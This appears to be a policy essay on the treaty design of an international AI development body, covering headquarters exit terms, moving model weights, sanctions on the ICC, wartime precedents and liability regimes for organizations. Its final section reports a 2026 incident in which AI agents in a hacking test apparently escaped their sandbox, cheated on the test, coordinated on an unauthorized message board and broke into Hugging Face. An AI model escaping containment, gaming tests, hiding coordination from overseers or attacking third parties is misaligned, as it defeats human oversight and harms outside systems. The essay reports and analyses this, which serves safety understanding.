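For an AI development body, the reasonable notice standard would favour whichever side needed more time. A body asked to leave could argue that the notice had to be long enough to build another data centre. If the body chose to leave, the host could ask for time to find another use for a power station built to supply it.

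Nobody had accused Egypt of breaking its agreement with the WHO. If a host seized the AI body's computers, the body could argue that general treaty law allowed it to end the agreement for a serious breach. Stating that right in the agreement would be safer.

### From London to Amsterdam

The European Medicines Agency (EMA), which evaluates medicines for the EU, had to leave London because of Brexit. Its move was probably among the easier kinds of relocation. The EMA is an EU agency rather than an independent treaty organization, so EU law governed the choice of its new home, and it had offices to move but no heavy machinery.

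*Opinion of Advocate General Bobek* (2021) gives the chronology of the EMA's move. The United Kingdom announced its withdrawal on 29 March 2017. In June the other 27 governments agreed on a procedure for moving the EMA and the European Banking Authority, with criteria that included being ready by the day of withdrawal. Governments submitted 27 offers for the two agencies. On 20 November the Italian and Dutch offers for the EMA tied in the final round, and the Netherlands won by drawing lots. The EU did not adopt the law naming Amsterdam as the seat until November 2018.

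The agency left London in March 2019, about two years after the British announcement. It spent most of its first year in Amsterdam in temporary offices because its permanent building was not ready. It also lost many employees and had to postpone some of its work. Italy and the city of Milan challenged the choice of Amsterdam in the EU's Court of Justice, which rejected their cases in July 2022, more than three years after the move.

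The London lease was harder to leave. The EMA's lease on its Canary Wharf offices ran until 2039, with about £500 million in rent still to pay and no right to end it early. The agency argued that Brexit had frustrated the lease. In English law, a contract is frustrated if events after signature make performance impossible or radically different from what the parties agreed.

In February 2019 the High Court in London rejected this argument. It found that the agency could still legally hold property in the United Kingdom and that the lease allowed it to find another tenant. The judge also thought the EU bore some responsibility for the agency's difficulties because of how it had arranged the agency's departure from London. The EMA dropped its appeal that July after subletting the offices to WeWork, an office-rental company, but remained liable to its landlord. WeWork filed for bankruptcy protection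 in the United States in 2023.

An AI development body that rents sites should ask each landlord for the right to end the lease if the host breaks the headquarters agreement. Landlords would probably charge higher rent in return, or ask the host government to guarantee the remaining payments.

### Moving the weights and moving the machines

An AI developer could move its model much faster than the EMA moved its offices. A two-terabyte file would take about 27 minutes to send at ten gigabits a second. Training data and saved checkpoints take up more space, and ten petabytes of them would take about nine days at 100 gigabits a second.

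The data centre would be much slower to replace. In 2024 xAI installed 100,000 chips in Memphis in about four months, but it used a former factory and brought in gas turbines for power. A new site with hundreds of megawatts would more often take two or three years, and connecting it to the grid can take longer. The body might be able to ship its chips abroad, but they would be of little use until it had a site with enough power and cooling.

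This difference would affect each side's bargaining position. Before construction, the body could choose between countries and ask for generous terms. Afterwards, the host could ask for more inspections or access to the models, knowing that the body would lose years of training capacity if it left.

The host's advantage would shrink as the chips aged. Suppose the body buys $20 billion of chips that last five years and lose value evenly. The chips on the host's territory would be worth $16 billion after one year and $4 billion after four. The body would then need new chips anyway and could put them in another country. It could also buy in smaller batches and place each one in a host country that had kept its promises, although the new chips would still need suitable buildings and power.

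A copy of the weights abroad would also weaken the host's position. Running a model usually takes far fewer chips than training it, so the body could continue to serve its members from a smaller site, even if it had to postpone the next model. Under Forethought's plan, half of the computing power would be outside the United States, which would make this fairly easy. But leaving would not recover any copy of the weights the host had already made.

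Because the body could send the weights abroad in 27 minutes, a host that wanted to keep them would have to cut the connection before announcing a dispute. The body would have an equally good reason to send them before complaining. Each side might therefore act first for fear that the other would, and the consultation required by the treaty would start too late.

The founders could reduce this danger by routinely sending encrypted copies to several countries from the first week of training, with the key split among those countries. If the host then cut the connection at the start of a dispute, it would gain only control over the work done since the last copy.

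### Exit terms in a headquarters agreement

The United Nations agreement contains some exit terms. Under Section 23, only the UN can decide to move its headquarters out of the district. If the UN leaves the United States, Section 24 ends the agreement but preserves the rules needed for an orderly departure. Section 22 lets either side require the transfer of the UN's land to the United States, and arbitrators set a fair price if the two cannot agree.

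The CERN Protocol is less protective, because any state can withdraw from it with one year's notice. CERN's host states would still be bound by their separate agreements with it if they withdrew. But a country that hosted an AI development body under only a protocol like this could end its obligations long before the body could build another data centre.

A host might not accept an agreement that only the organization could end, but it could accept longer notice and detailed terms for a move:

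- The host must give four years' notice to end the agreement. The immunities, visas and electricity supply continue until the body has removed or destroyed its last storage drive.
- The body may send weights, data and chips to any other member state without an export licence or duty. It may not send them to a non-member without the host's consent, which should make this term easier for the host to accept.
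- The host may buy the buildings and power equipment at a fair price set by arbitrators. The body keeps the chips, and inspectors from several members watch it erase or destroy any drives it leaves behind.
- If an emergency arbitrator finds a serious breach, the body may leave immediately.

The host should also promise to delete any copies of the weights it holds, but the other founders could not easily check that it had. Financial terms would be easier to enforce. With $20 billion of chips lasting five years, each month of lost use would cost the body about $330 million in depreciation alone. The host could agree in advance to pay that amount for every month it unlawfully kept a site closed.

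A government that had just taken over a data centre might refuse to pay compensation. But in Forethought's plan, the United States would own 52% of the body and receive a share of its profits. The treaty could let the body deduct any compensation the United States owed from that share without going to court, as long as the United States had no vote on the deduction.

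## War, sanctions and pressure from great powers

A government might want a technology badly enough to break a treaty and pay compensation. Few organizations have owned anything that valuable, but several have faced a great power that wanted to take their gold or files, or to make them obey.

### Three organizations in the Second World War

The International Labour Office, the permanent staff of the International Labour Organization (ILO), was based in Geneva. After France fell in June 1940, Germany, Italy and Vichy France surrounded Switzerland. The office's American director, John Winant, asked the United States to take his staff. It refused, but Canada agreed, and about forty people moved to McGill University in Montreal that August. The ILO held a conference in New York the next year and returned to Geneva in 1948. Switzerland had broken no promise to the ILO, but Winant expected that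 the office would soon be unable to work freely there. He needed to move only people and papers.

The Bank for International Settlements (BIS), a bank for central banks, stayed in Basel. Its 1930 charter makes the bank and the deposits it holds immune from seizure and expropriation "in time of peace and in time of war". German troops occupied Prague on 15 March 1939. Within days, under German threats, the directors of Czechoslovakia's national bank signed an order to transfer 23.1 tonnes of gold from the national bank's account at the BIS to the account of Germany's central bank, the Reichsbank. The gold was in London, in the BIS's account at the Bank of England. The BIS carried out the order because the account holder had signed it correctly. A second order, for almost 27 tonnes that the Czechoslovak bank held in London in its own name, failed after Britain froze Czechoslovak assets.

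The immunity of the Bank for International Settlements did not help because Germany never seized anything from the bank. An AI development body that split its encryption key among the founders could have the same problem, since an occupied or threatened government might hand over its share with valid signatures. The founders could reduce this risk by suspending the share of any member under occupation and waiting several days before every decryption.

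The BIS kept its legal independence throughout the war, with an American president and staff from both sides. It also remained useful to Germany, which paid it interest partly in gold. Investigators later traced 3.7 tonnes of that gold to looting in Belgium and the Netherlands, and the BIS returned it.

The International Criminal Police Commission, the forerunner of Interpol, lost its independence entirely. Police officials had founded it in 1923 without a treaty. The Vienna police supplied its offices, and from 1934 their chief was automatically its president. Germany annexed Austria in March 1938 and replaced the Vienna police chief, which gave it control of the presidency. Reinhard Heydrich, the head of Germany's security police, became president in 1940 and moved the headquarters and its files to Berlin.

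The strength of the legal texts explains little of this. The ILO could move to another country, and the BIS had a neutral host that was not invaded and customers on both sides of the war. The police commission depended on one country for its building, staff and leadership, so control of Vienna brought control of the commission. An AI development body that relied on American contractors in American data centres would be more like the police commission than the ILO, even with a much better treaty.

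### The removal of José Bustani

A powerful member can also put pressure on an organization through its own procedures. José Bustani, a Brazilian diplomat, was the first head of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, which inspects chemical sites under a 1993 treaty. The member states had unanimously reappointed him until 2005. In early 2002 the United States, which paid 22% of the budget, accused him of mismanagement and called for him to leave. Bustani believed the real reason was his effort to bring Iraq into the treaty, because inspections there would have weakened the case for an invasion.

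On 22 April 2002 the member states voted 48 to 7 to dismiss Bustani, with 43 abstentions. He complained to the ILO's tribunal, which ruled for him in July 2003. The judges held that international officials, including the head of an organization, must be protected from dismissal at the members' political discretion if they are to be independent. They set aside the decision and awarded him his lost salary and €50,000 in moral damages. By then another director had been in office for a year, and the invasion of Iraq had happened.

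Immunity from arrest or lawsuits was irrelevant, since nobody had tried to arrest or sue him. If Forethought's organization could dismiss its director by simple majority, the United States could remove the director without persuading the other members. The founders should require a large majority for dismissal, give each founder an equal vote, and list the permitted grounds. They could also keep the director in office until a tribunal has ruled on an urgent complaint.

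### Sanctions on the International Criminal Court

The International Criminal Court (ICC) in The Hague tries people accused of war crimes, genocide and similar offences. The agreement that gives it strong immunities binds only the states that have joined that agreement, and the United States has not.

In *Executive Order 14203*, Trump (2025) accused the International Criminal Court of "illegitimate and baseless actions" against the United States and Israel. The court had issued arrest warrants for Israel's prime minister and former defence minister, and had earlier investigated American personnel in Afghanistan. The order lets the government sanction people by freezing their assets under US jurisdiction and barring Americans from dealing with them.

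The first person listed was Karim Khan, then the court's chief prosecutor, whom the member states removed in July 2026 over misconduct. Just Security's *New International Criminal Court Sanctions and the Threat to U.S. Democracy* lists the later additions: four judges in June 2025, two judges and both deputy prosecutors that August, two more judges in December, and the court's president and a senior trial lawyer in August 2026. These additions brought the number of people listed from the court to 13, including nine of its 18 judges. The State Department's total of 17 appears to include a United Nations expert, Francesca Albanese, and three Palestinian human rights groups as well.

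Most of the judges live in the Netherlands, and Dutch law does not require anyone there to obey the American order. Kimberly Prost, a Canadian judge, nevertheless lost credit cards issued in the Netherlands and Canada, according to Cybernews' *US sanctions on the ICC strengthen the case for European tech sovereignty*. Nicolas Guillou, a French judge, cannot use a Visa or Mastercard, or order online if the sale passes through an American company. Some of the judges also lost health insurance. Banks outside the United States comply because they could otherwise lose access to the American banking system, according to Human Rights Watch's *US Sanctions on ICC Put Global Justice at Risk* (2026).

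### The prosecutor's email

In May 2025 news outlets claimed that Microsoft had cut off Khan's official email account because of the sanctions. Microsoft denied suspending services to the court but acknowledged that it had been in contact with the court during the process that disconnected the sanctioned official. Khan lost the service in both versions, which differ over whether Microsoft or the court made the decision.

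For an AI development body, who disconnected the official matters less than it seems to. Either Microsoft, an American company, cut off a senior court official's access to his own correspondence, or the threat alone led the court to do so to avoid endangering everyone else's service. Either way, nobody entered the court's premises or touched its archives in a way that its immunities clearly forbid.

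The court has since started to replace Microsoft's office programs with openDesk, a German open-source package. Outlook India's *US Imposes Sanctions On ICC Hours After Former Judge Wins Nobel*, which draws on Reuters, describes the change as affecting some office computers, whereas Infokava's *ICC under US sanctions* describes it as complete.

### From officials to the whole court

On 9 October 2026 the United States sanctioned the International Criminal Court itself. Secretary of State Marco Rubio said the aim was "crippling its ability to operate". The same day, the Treasury issued four licences that for now permit much of what the sanctions forbid. According to National Law Review's *U.S. Sanctions the International Criminal Court Itself*, the broadest licence covers member states' contributions, salaries, rent, utilities and insurance, but expires on 7 April 2027. The State Department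 may adjust it depending on whether the court's members make "meaningful progress" on American concerns.

Another licence, with no end date, allows cloud services, data storage and business software. An American scholar quoted by Cybernews sees it as an attempt to avoid driving Europeans away from American technology companies, which hold about 70% of Europe's cloud market. But the licence does not permit exports that US law otherwise controls. This restriction may matter little to a court, but it would be far more serious for an AI laboratory because the most advanced chips are controlled exports.

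The ICC has paid part of its staff's 2026 salaries in advance and ended a contract with a French insurer. Japan, its largest contributor, agreed to pay its 2027 contribution early. That contribution would cover nearly two months of the court's spending, according to UA.News' *ICC President Akane to urge states to support court after US sanctions*. Diplomats have discussed having the European Central Bank handle the court's money.

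The annual meeting of the International Criminal Court's members moved from New York to The Hague because US sanctions and visa restrictions would have kept some participants away. When it opened on 30 November, governments disagreed about how to respond. ABC News' *Under sanctions from Washington, the International Criminal Court holds its annual meeting* (2026) reports that diplomats had circulated ideas such as ending the court's power to prosecute sitting heads of state. Seven countries had announced their withdrawal within a year, and Chad cited the United States as a reason. Diplomats cited in *International Criminal Court meets under cloud of US sanctions* (2026) expected no agreement on reforms that week.

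Human Rights Watch's *ICC* (2026) calls on the European Union to activate its Blocking Statute, which forbids European companies from complying with certain foreign sanctions. The statute would give a Dutch bank a legal reason to keep the court as a customer, but the bank would have to choose between facing a European penalty and losing access to dollars. After the United States restored its sanctions on Iran in 2018, many large European companies left Iran despite the statute.

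### Who has won in American courts

American judges have protected Americans who help the court much more readily than the court's own officials. In July 2025 a judge in Maine blocked enforcement against two human rights advocates, and Judge Jesse Furman in New York permanently protected two law professors. Both relied on the constitutional right to free speech. When an American prosecutor at the court sued, the government gave him a licence to continue working. (Just Security's article, which describes these cases, is by one of the professors who won.)

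In October 2026 Furman also protected two advocacy groups that wanted to give the court evidence. He ruled on 23 November that the protection for such speech should extend permanently to everyone, according to JNS's *International Criminal Court judges lose bid to block Trump sanctions*.

On the same day, however, Furman rejected most of a lawsuit by Prost and two other sanctioned judges. They had argued that the President had exceeded his emergency powers and that freezing the New York bank accounts of two of them was unconstitutional. Furman cited the broad authority that Congress had given the President, and allowed only the claim that the decisions to list them were arbitrary to proceed (Fredly, 2026, *Judge Refuses To Block Trump's Sanctions On ICC Judges*). He called the sanctions a sharp departure from American tradition, but said "this court is not free to second-guess" them.

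An AI development body could expect similar treatment if the United States sanctioned it. An American academic might keep the right to advise it on safety, because advice is speech, but a company could hardly defend selling it chips on the same ground.

### Members that leave, and partners that lose access

On 7 January 2026 President Trump ordered the United States to withdraw from 66 international organizations, 31 of them part of the United Nations system. One was IRENA, the renewable energy agency, which could not use its arbitration procedure to keep a member that wanted to leave. The United States completed its separate withdrawal from the World Health Organization about two weeks later, after the required year's notice.

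Most of the 66 lost American money or participation but could continue their work. An AI development body would lose much more if half its computers were on American soil. A President may be able to withdraw from a treaty without Congress. In 1979 the Supreme Court dismissed a challenge to President Carter's decision to end a defence treaty with Taiwan, without settling who has the power to end treaties. The founders would therefore need long notice periods both for ending a headquarters agreement and for leaving the organization, and a clause that keeps the organization's sites protected after a host leaves.

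An organization can also end its relationship with a state, as CERN did with Russia. CERN's council chose not to renew their co-operation agreement, which expired on 30 November 2024, and about 500 researchers at Russian institutions lost their access. The experiments could continue because Russia had never been a member and CERN had no accelerators there. Other countries still had to take over some equipment and costs. An AI development body would find it harder to exclude its host state, because the host would still have the data centre and the engineers who lived nearby.

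CERN kept a separate agreement with the Joint Institute for Nuclear Research, a treaty organization near Moscow that gets most of its budget from Russia, although Ukraine objected. The institute's legal personality evidently mattered to CERN's members, who treated it as distinct from the Russian state. Foreign governments might not treat an AI laboratory in Virginia as distinct from the United States if Americans held a majority on its board.

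### Inspectors at an occupied nuclear plant

Russian troops captured Europe's largest nuclear plant, at Zaporizhzhia in southern Ukraine, on 4 March 2022. The IAEA sent a mission that September and left inspectors there. Both Russia and Ukraine are members of the agency, and both had reason to want a neutral account of the plant's condition. But Russia claimed the plant as its own and did not withdraw, despite the agency's repeated calls to do so.

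The inspectors have had to ask the occupiers for access, which has sometimes come late or not at all. In December 2024 a drone badly damaged one of the agency's vehicles during a team rotation. Even so, in autumn 2025, after the plant had been without outside electricity for about a month, the agency negotiated local ceasefires so that crews could repair the power lines.

This is fairly good evidence that inspectors can remain at a seized site, but weaker evidence that they could protect an AI data centre. Russia also has an interest in preventing a nuclear accident, and the inspectors' reports do not stop it from holding the plant. A government that had seized a data centre might accept inspectors who checked the model for dangerous behaviour, but it would not want witnesses while it copied the weights. The founders could at least give inspectors an express right to stay at a site during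 a conflict and equip them with their own satellite link.

### What an AI developer buys, and from whom

An AI development body would need far more from outside suppliers than a court does. Most of the companies that could supply it are American, and several of them could disrupt its work without entering the data centre.

| What the body would buy | Main suppliers | What would happen if they had to stop |
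|---|---|---|
| AI chips | Nvidia, AMD and Google design them in the United States; TSMC in Taiwan makes most of them | Chips the body owns keep working, but it cannot replace or add to them |
| Memory for AI chips | SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea, Micron in the United States | Manufacturers cannot complete new chips |
| Rented computing power | Amazon, Microsoft and Google | Training stops as soon as the company cuts access |
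| Software that runs the chips | Mostly Nvidia | Installed versions keep working but receive no repairs |
| Network equipment | Nvidia, Broadcom and Arista | New sites and repairs take longer |
| Email, office and security programs | Mostly Microsoft and Google | The body has to find and install replacements |
| Payments | US banks, and foreign banks that depend on them | Salaries and bills go unpaid |
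| Turbines and transformers | GE Vernova in the United States, Siemens Energy in Germany, Mitsubishi in Japan | New data centres open late |

Buying chips from foreign manufacturers might not solve the problem, because American export rules can apply to a chip made abroad if the factory uses American technology. In 2020 the United States used such a rule to stop TSMC from making advanced chips for the Chinese company Huawei. Sanctions would also stop American contractors from building the body's models unless they obtained a licence.

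Countries other than the United States could also restrict exports. In April 2025 China restricted exports of several rare earth metals, which manufacturers use in electric motors and other equipment. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines needed for the most advanced chips. If Washington cut off the organization, founding states with a place in this supply chain could threaten to withhold their own products. But carrying out the threat would be costly and would only slowly hurt a country that already had plenty of chips.

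The treaty could forbid members from applying sanctions or export controls to the body, its staff or its suppliers. Since Furman deferred to the powers Congress had given the President, the body's American founders should also ask Congress to exempt it from the emergency powers law, an exemption that a President could not remove alone.

Practical precautions are easier to rely on. Besides owning its chips, the body could store a year's supply of spare parts, use open-source software wherever it works well enough, and keep money in several currencies at the founders' central banks. It would still depend on the world's chip factories, but it could finish a training run already under way.

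### Would any state honour immunity for a decisive technology?

Sceptics argue that governments respect an organization's immunities because they would gain very little by violating them. CERN's host states, for example, have had little reason to seize it. If an AI system could give its owner a lasting military advantage, the host might decide that this advantage was worth more than any treaty, and the other founders might soon be too weak to punish it.

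The best historical evidence for this view comes from nuclear weapons. Britain sent leading scientists to the wartime atomic bomb project in the United States, and in 1943 Churchill and Roosevelt agreed in Quebec on how their countries would work together. In 1946 Congress passed a law that cut Britain off from most American nuclear information. Britain had to build its own bomb, which it tested in 1952, and full co-operation resumed only in 1958.

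But the Quebec agreement was secret, and many members of Congress did not know about it when they voted. Britain also owned none of the American factories and had no share of the weapons. A public treaty that put plants in several countries would be harder to abandon. Britain, Germany and the Netherlands have jointly owned Urenco's uranium-enrichment business since the early 1970s, with plants in all three countries, and none has seized it. Urenco has none of CERN's immunities, so shared ownership may have done more than legal protection to prevent a seizure. Urenco's technology could help make nuclear weapons, but none of the three governments needed to take it from the others to be secure.

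A rough calculation helps to show what the disagreement depends on. Suppose the technology is worth V if the founders share it, and the host's share is s. Having the technology alone is worth W to the host, a seizure would succeed with probability p, and the penalties would cost C. If a failed seizure leaves the host with nothing, it gains by seizing when:

pW − C > sV

If penalties are ignored, the United States, with a 52% share, would expect to gain from seizure only if its chance of success exceeded 52%, assuming sole possession is worth the same as the whole shared project (W = V). If sole possession is worth three times as much, a chance of about 17% is enough. This calculation leaves out morality, domestic politics and fear of war, and nobody could measure V or W precisely. Still, it shows why a majority stake might deter a takeover of a profitable technology but not of a decisive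 one.

The design of the treaty affects how much a host would gain by seizing the body. If other developers were only a few months behind, a host that seized the body's model would gain only a short lead. But the consortium that Hausenloy and colleagues propose would have a monopoly on advanced AI, and the organization that Forethought describes would control who could do the largest training runs. A host that seized either of them might have no rival left. Restrictions meant to make AI development safer would therefore make a takeover more tempting.

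Legal protection still has some value against such a host. Soldiers and officials may hesitate to carry out a plainly illegal order, and a clear breach would make it easier for the other founders to agree on a response. Immunity would probably matter most in the years before anyone thought the technology decisive, when a host might want to inspect more than it should or delay visas for people from a rival state, but would not risk ending the project. Once the technology was seen as decisive, the treaty would probably not be enough by itself, as the sceptics argue.

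Technical measures could then matter more than further promises. Dividing the encryption key and the computers among several countries would lower p. Giving every founder a working copy of each model would lower W, but would also reduce secrecy.

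## Who pays for the organization's debts and for harm it causes

An AI development body that caused a disaster might owe far more than it could pay, and its victims would want the member governments to pay the rest. In the 1980s, creditors of the International Tin Council tried to make its member governments pay its debts, and lost in every English court that heard the case.

### The Tin Council's debts

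The council, whose leaked papers led to the ruling on archives, bought tin when the price was low and sold it when the price was high. According to Hansard (1985), the official record of the British parliament, its members, 23 states and the European Economic Community, initially contributed cash and metal worth about £139 million, the equivalent of 19,666 tonnes of tin at £7,084 a tonne. Britain contributed £8 million of this.

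The council could also borrow. The early tin agreements rested on the assumption that the council would always have enough tin to sell to cover its debts. By 1985 supporting the price had become so expensive that the governments refused to provide more money. On 24 October the council's manager announced that he could not meet his commitments, and the London Metal Exchange closed the tin market the same day, according to the legal database i-law.

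The council's gross commitments exceeded £800 million, almost six times what its members had first contributed. Its net losses were smaller because it would have received tin for some of that money. Britain offered to pay its share and urged the other members to do the same, but Hansard (1986) records that talks with the banks and brokers had collapsed by March.

The creditors sued the members, and the case ended in the House of Lords' *Australia & New Zealand Banking Group Ltd., et al. v. Australia* (1989). The Law Lords unanimously rejected four arguments:

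- **The council was only a name under which the governments traded.** A British order of 1972 had given it "the legal capacities of a body corporate", which made it a legal person separate from its members.
- **The members were liable alongside the council, or as its guarantors.** In English law only the parties to a contract are liable on it, and the members had signed none of the contracts.
- **International law made members liable unless the treaty excluded this.** Lord Templeman saw no plausible evidence of such a rule. English judges could not have enforced it anyway, because Parliament had not enacted it.
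- **The council had signed the contracts as its members' agent.** The order allowed it to make contracts for itself.

One creditor that had won a judgment against the council asked the court to appoint a receiver to collect the money that the members supposedly owed the council under the tin treaty. This request failed too, because Parliament had not enacted that treaty either.

Lord Templeman also warned that if each member owed the whole debt, every creditor would claim it from Britain, the easiest member to sue in London. Britain would then have to recover money from governments that disagreed about how to split the debt. Some might offer an equal share, and others only a share in proportion to the capital they had agreed to provide.

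Lord Griffiths agreed with the result but thought the creditors had suffered "a grave injustice". He quoted a minister who had assured Parliament in 1944 that an international organization could not leave a British contractor without redress. He thought the members should in fairness pay in proportion to their contributions to the council's stock of tin, but that only diplomacy could bring this about.

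A diplomatic settlement of £182.5 million was payable on 30 March 1990, and Britain would pay up to £31.79 million of it, according to Hansard (1990). Britain's share was up to 17%, although it had provided less than 6% of the initial capital. It may have agreed to pay more because London's banks and metal traders had suffered much of the damage. The creditors waited more than four years and received less than a quarter of the gross commitments.

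### The helicopters that Westland never built

An arbitration between Westland, a British helicopter manufacturer, and the Arab Organization for Industrialization initially had the opposite outcome. Egypt, Saudi Arabia, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates had founded the arms organization, which agreed in the late 1970s to make 250 Lynx helicopters with Westland. It broke up after Egypt made peace with Israel. Egypt took the assets, which were on its territory (Fagan, 1993, *Westland triumphs in pounds 400m battle*).

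On 5 March 1984, arbitrators held the four member states of the Arab Organization for Industrialization responsible alongside the organization. According to *Westland Helicopters Ltd v Arab Organization for Industrialization* (2016), this was the first time an arbitral tribunal had decided whether states were responsible for an international organization's wrongs. The founding treaty did not exclude the members' liability, and the arbitrators thought that those who go into business should normally answer for the resulting debts.

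Egypt challenged the award in Switzerland and won, first in Geneva in 1987 and then in the Federal Supreme Court on 19 July 1988. The Swiss judges treated the organization as a separate legal person, so its agreement to arbitrate did not bind Egypt. The commentary *Arab Organization for Industrialization and others v Westland Helicopters Ltd* (2016) credits this ruling with preparing the way for the modern view that membership alone does not make a state responsible. But the judges only had to decide whether Egypt had agreed to arbitration, so the case is less direct authority on debts than the House of Lords' decision.

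The arbitration continued against the other three states but not Egypt. In 1991 the arbitrators held those three liable if the organization did not pay, and in 1993 they awarded Westland £385 million, more than twice the company's stock market value. Egypt had kept the factories but owed Westland nothing under the award. If a host seized an AI development body's data centres, the other founders could similarly lose the machines and still owe the debts, unless the treaty made the host responsible for them.

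### The general rules of 2011

The International Law Commission drafted general articles on who is responsible for an international organization's wrongful acts. The UN General Assembly's *Responsibility of international organizations* (2011) took note of these articles and commended them to governments, but left open whether they should become a treaty. The articles are binding only where they reflect existing law.

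That is hard to establish because few cases exist. The Commission's own rapporteur complained of the shortage of practice during the drafting, according to a United Nations record. The French international lawyer Alain Pellet has a more basic objection, which is that the Commission based the articles closely on its rules for states, although organizations are very different from them.

Under Articles 3 and 4, an organization is responsible for an act that breaches its international obligations and that international law treats as its own. It must make full reparation for such an act. Acts of its officials and agents count as its own, even when they disobey instructions. An agent can be any person or entity the organization asks to carry out one of its functions, so a company that trained models for an AI development body might well qualify.

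These rules apply only to breaches of international law. Failing to repay a bank usually breaks a contract, and selling faulty software may break national law, but neither necessarily breaches international law. The articles also do not settle whether an individual victim can claim anything directly.

A member state is responsible only in particular cases:

- It knowingly helps the organization commit the wrong, or directs and controls it, and the act would also have been wrongful for that state. Voting under the organization's rules does not count as such.
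- It coerces the organization into the act and knows the circumstances.
- Under Article 61, it avoids one of its own international duties by having the organization do what it may not do itself.
- Under Article 62, it has accepted responsibility towards the victim, or has led the victim to rely on its responsibility. The victim would normally have to claim from the organization first.

If the United States used its 52% of the votes in Forethought's organization to approve a reckless training run, the vote alone would not make the United States responsible under these articles. It could be responsible if American officials bypassed the board and gave orders directly to the engineers. Article 61 might apply if a member had promised in a treaty not to build a certain cyber weapon and then had the organization build it.

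Article 40 requires an organization to seek money for reparation from its members, as far as its rules allow. The members must do whatever those rules require. Forethought's draft treaty has no liability clause, so Article 40 would add little.

### Should members have this protection?

Governments would probably argue that an organization can be independent only if its members are protected from its debts. A member that could be liable for all of them would want to approve each loan and training run, and a small country might refuse to join. New Zealand, for example, could hardly accept unlimited liability for decisions that the United States could make alone. In 1995 the Institut de Droit International, an association of international lawyers, found no general rule making members liable and advised against developing one, partly because such a rule could discourage states from creating organizations.

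Lord Templeman added that commercial creditors deal with a corporation at their own risk unless they obtain a guarantee or security. A chip supplier could protect itself by asking an AI development body for payment in advance, and a bank could ask the founders to guarantee a loan.

People who have never dealt with the organization, such as a patient whose hospital loses its records in a cyberattack, have no chance to ask for a guarantee. Members' protection from liability also gives them a reason to take too many risks, since they would share the profits of Forethought's organization and leave most of a very large loss to strangers. Shareholders in private companies have a similar advantage, but victims can sue a company in an ordinary court, and a government can make it buy insurance. The protection is therefore easier to justify for loans than for accidents.

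The ITER Agreement expressly protects the fusion project's members from liability. If compensation exceeds the project's insurance and available budget, the members must consult about increasing the budget, which requires a unanimous decision. Payment is therefore more likely than it would be without a duty to consult, but any one of the seven members could still block the increase.

### Claims after a satellite crash

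The main alternative is in the 1972 Space Liability Convention. A state that launches a satellite must pay for damage the satellite causes on the ground or to an aircraft in flight, even if the state was not at fault. An international organization can accept these rules by declaration if most of its members have joined both this convention and the Outer Space Treaty. The European Space Agency has made such a declaration.

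Article XXII, reproduced in SSI's *SPS International Agreements*, then makes the organization and its members that are parties to the convention jointly and severally liable. This means that each of them can owe the whole sum. The claimant must follow a set order:

1. A government presents the claim to the organization.
2. The two sides agree on the compensation, or a claims commission determines it.
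3. If the organization has not paid the sum due within six months, the claimant can demand it from any member that is a party.

The six months begin only when a sum is due, so a dispute about the amount could make the wait much longer. When two states jointly cause damage to a third, the *Convention on International Liability for Damage Caused by Space Objects* divides the cost between them according to fault, or equally if nobody can establish the extent of their fault. The victim can still claim full compensation from either state. Article XXII has no similar formula for dividing the cost among an organization's members, so the founders of an AI development body would need to add one.

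Individuals cannot bring claims under the convention themselves, because governments make the claims through diplomatic channels, as LegaCarta's *Convention on International Liability for Damage Caused by Space Objects* explains. The convention also excludes damage to the launching state's own citizens. If an AI treaty copied this exclusion for every member, American and Dutch victims would have to rely on national law, even though they might be among the largest groups harmed.

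The convention has rarely been tested. After a Soviet satellite with a nuclear reactor broke up over northern Canada in 1978, Canada claimed about C$6 million and accepted C$3 million in 1981. No government appears to have collected compensation from an organization's members under Article XXII.

### Nuclear liability funds

Nuclear law lets victims bring claims themselves. Under the usual international rules, the operator of a nuclear plant must pay for nuclear damage even if it was not at fault, and its suppliers are largely protected from liability. The operator must have insurance or other financial security, and the courts of one country normally hear all the claims.

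Many western European countries use public money to supplement what the operator of a nuclear plant pays. Under rules in force since 2022, the operator covers at least the first €700 million. The country where the plant is located then raises the total to €1.2 billion, and all participating countries together raise it to €1.5 billion. The United States instead has a fund to which the operators of all its large reactors would contribute after a serious accident at any one of them. Together with insurance, the fund would provide about $16 billion.

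The 2011 Fukushima disaster shows how small these sums could be compared with the harm. The plant's owner, TEPCO, has paid more than ¥10 trillion in compensation, mostly with money from a fund backed by the Japanese government. The European limit of €1.5 billion would have covered only a few per cent of that.

An AI development body could borrow the compulsory insurance and the single court, and let that court hear claims despite the body's immunity. The American fund would be harder to copy. If the body had a monopoly on advanced AI, as Hausenloy and colleagues propose, it would have no competitors to share the cost, so member governments would have to provide the money.

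### The cholera victims in Haiti

Victims of the cholera epidemic in Haiti had no court to hear their claims, even though the organization responsible, the UN, still had money. In October 2010 cholera spread from a river near a camp of UN peacekeepers from Nepal. Scientists found strong evidence that the peacekeepers had brought the disease and that sewage from the camp had reached the water. More than 800,000 people fell ill and nearly 10,000 died.

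The 1946 convention on the UN's immunities requires the UN to provide a way of settling private claims. The organization's agreement with Haiti promised a claims commission, but the UN never set one up. About 5,000 victims filed claims with the UN in November 2011, and in February 2013 the UN refused to consider them because doing so would involve reviewing political and policy matters. The victims then sued in New York, and the American courts upheld the UN's immunity.

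The claimants had asked for at least $100,000 for each death and $50,000 for each illness. If everyone who fell ill had received that, the UN would have owed about $40 billion, several times its annual spending on peacekeeping at the time. This could help explain why the UN resisted the claims, although it never let an independent tribunal decide whether they were valid or how much they were worth.

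In December 2016 the Secretary-General apologized and announced a $400 million plan to fight cholera and support the victims. The plan relied on voluntary contributions, and by 2020 the UN had raised only about 5% of the money.

An AI development body could also describe the release of a model as a policy decision and refuse to hear claims about it. The founders could prevent this by having an independent tribunal, rather than the body itself, decide which claims can be heard. They would also need to fund any awards in advance. The UN General Assembly can at least require members to contribute to its budget, whereas Forethought's draft does not clearly require investors to put in more money after a disaster.

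### The intrusion into Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, without any person directing them to. OpenAI had been testing the hacking abilities of several models with reduced safeguards. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents escaped their isolated test environment, and many of them were trying to cheat on the test.

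METR and Redwood Research, which study risks from AI, investigated the agents' behaviour. Summarizing their report in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Greenblatt (2026) writes that about 1,200 agents used an unauthorized message board and about 700 joined the attack. The investigators did not examine how far the agents had compromised Hugging Face, so their report does not confirm OpenAI's account of the damage.

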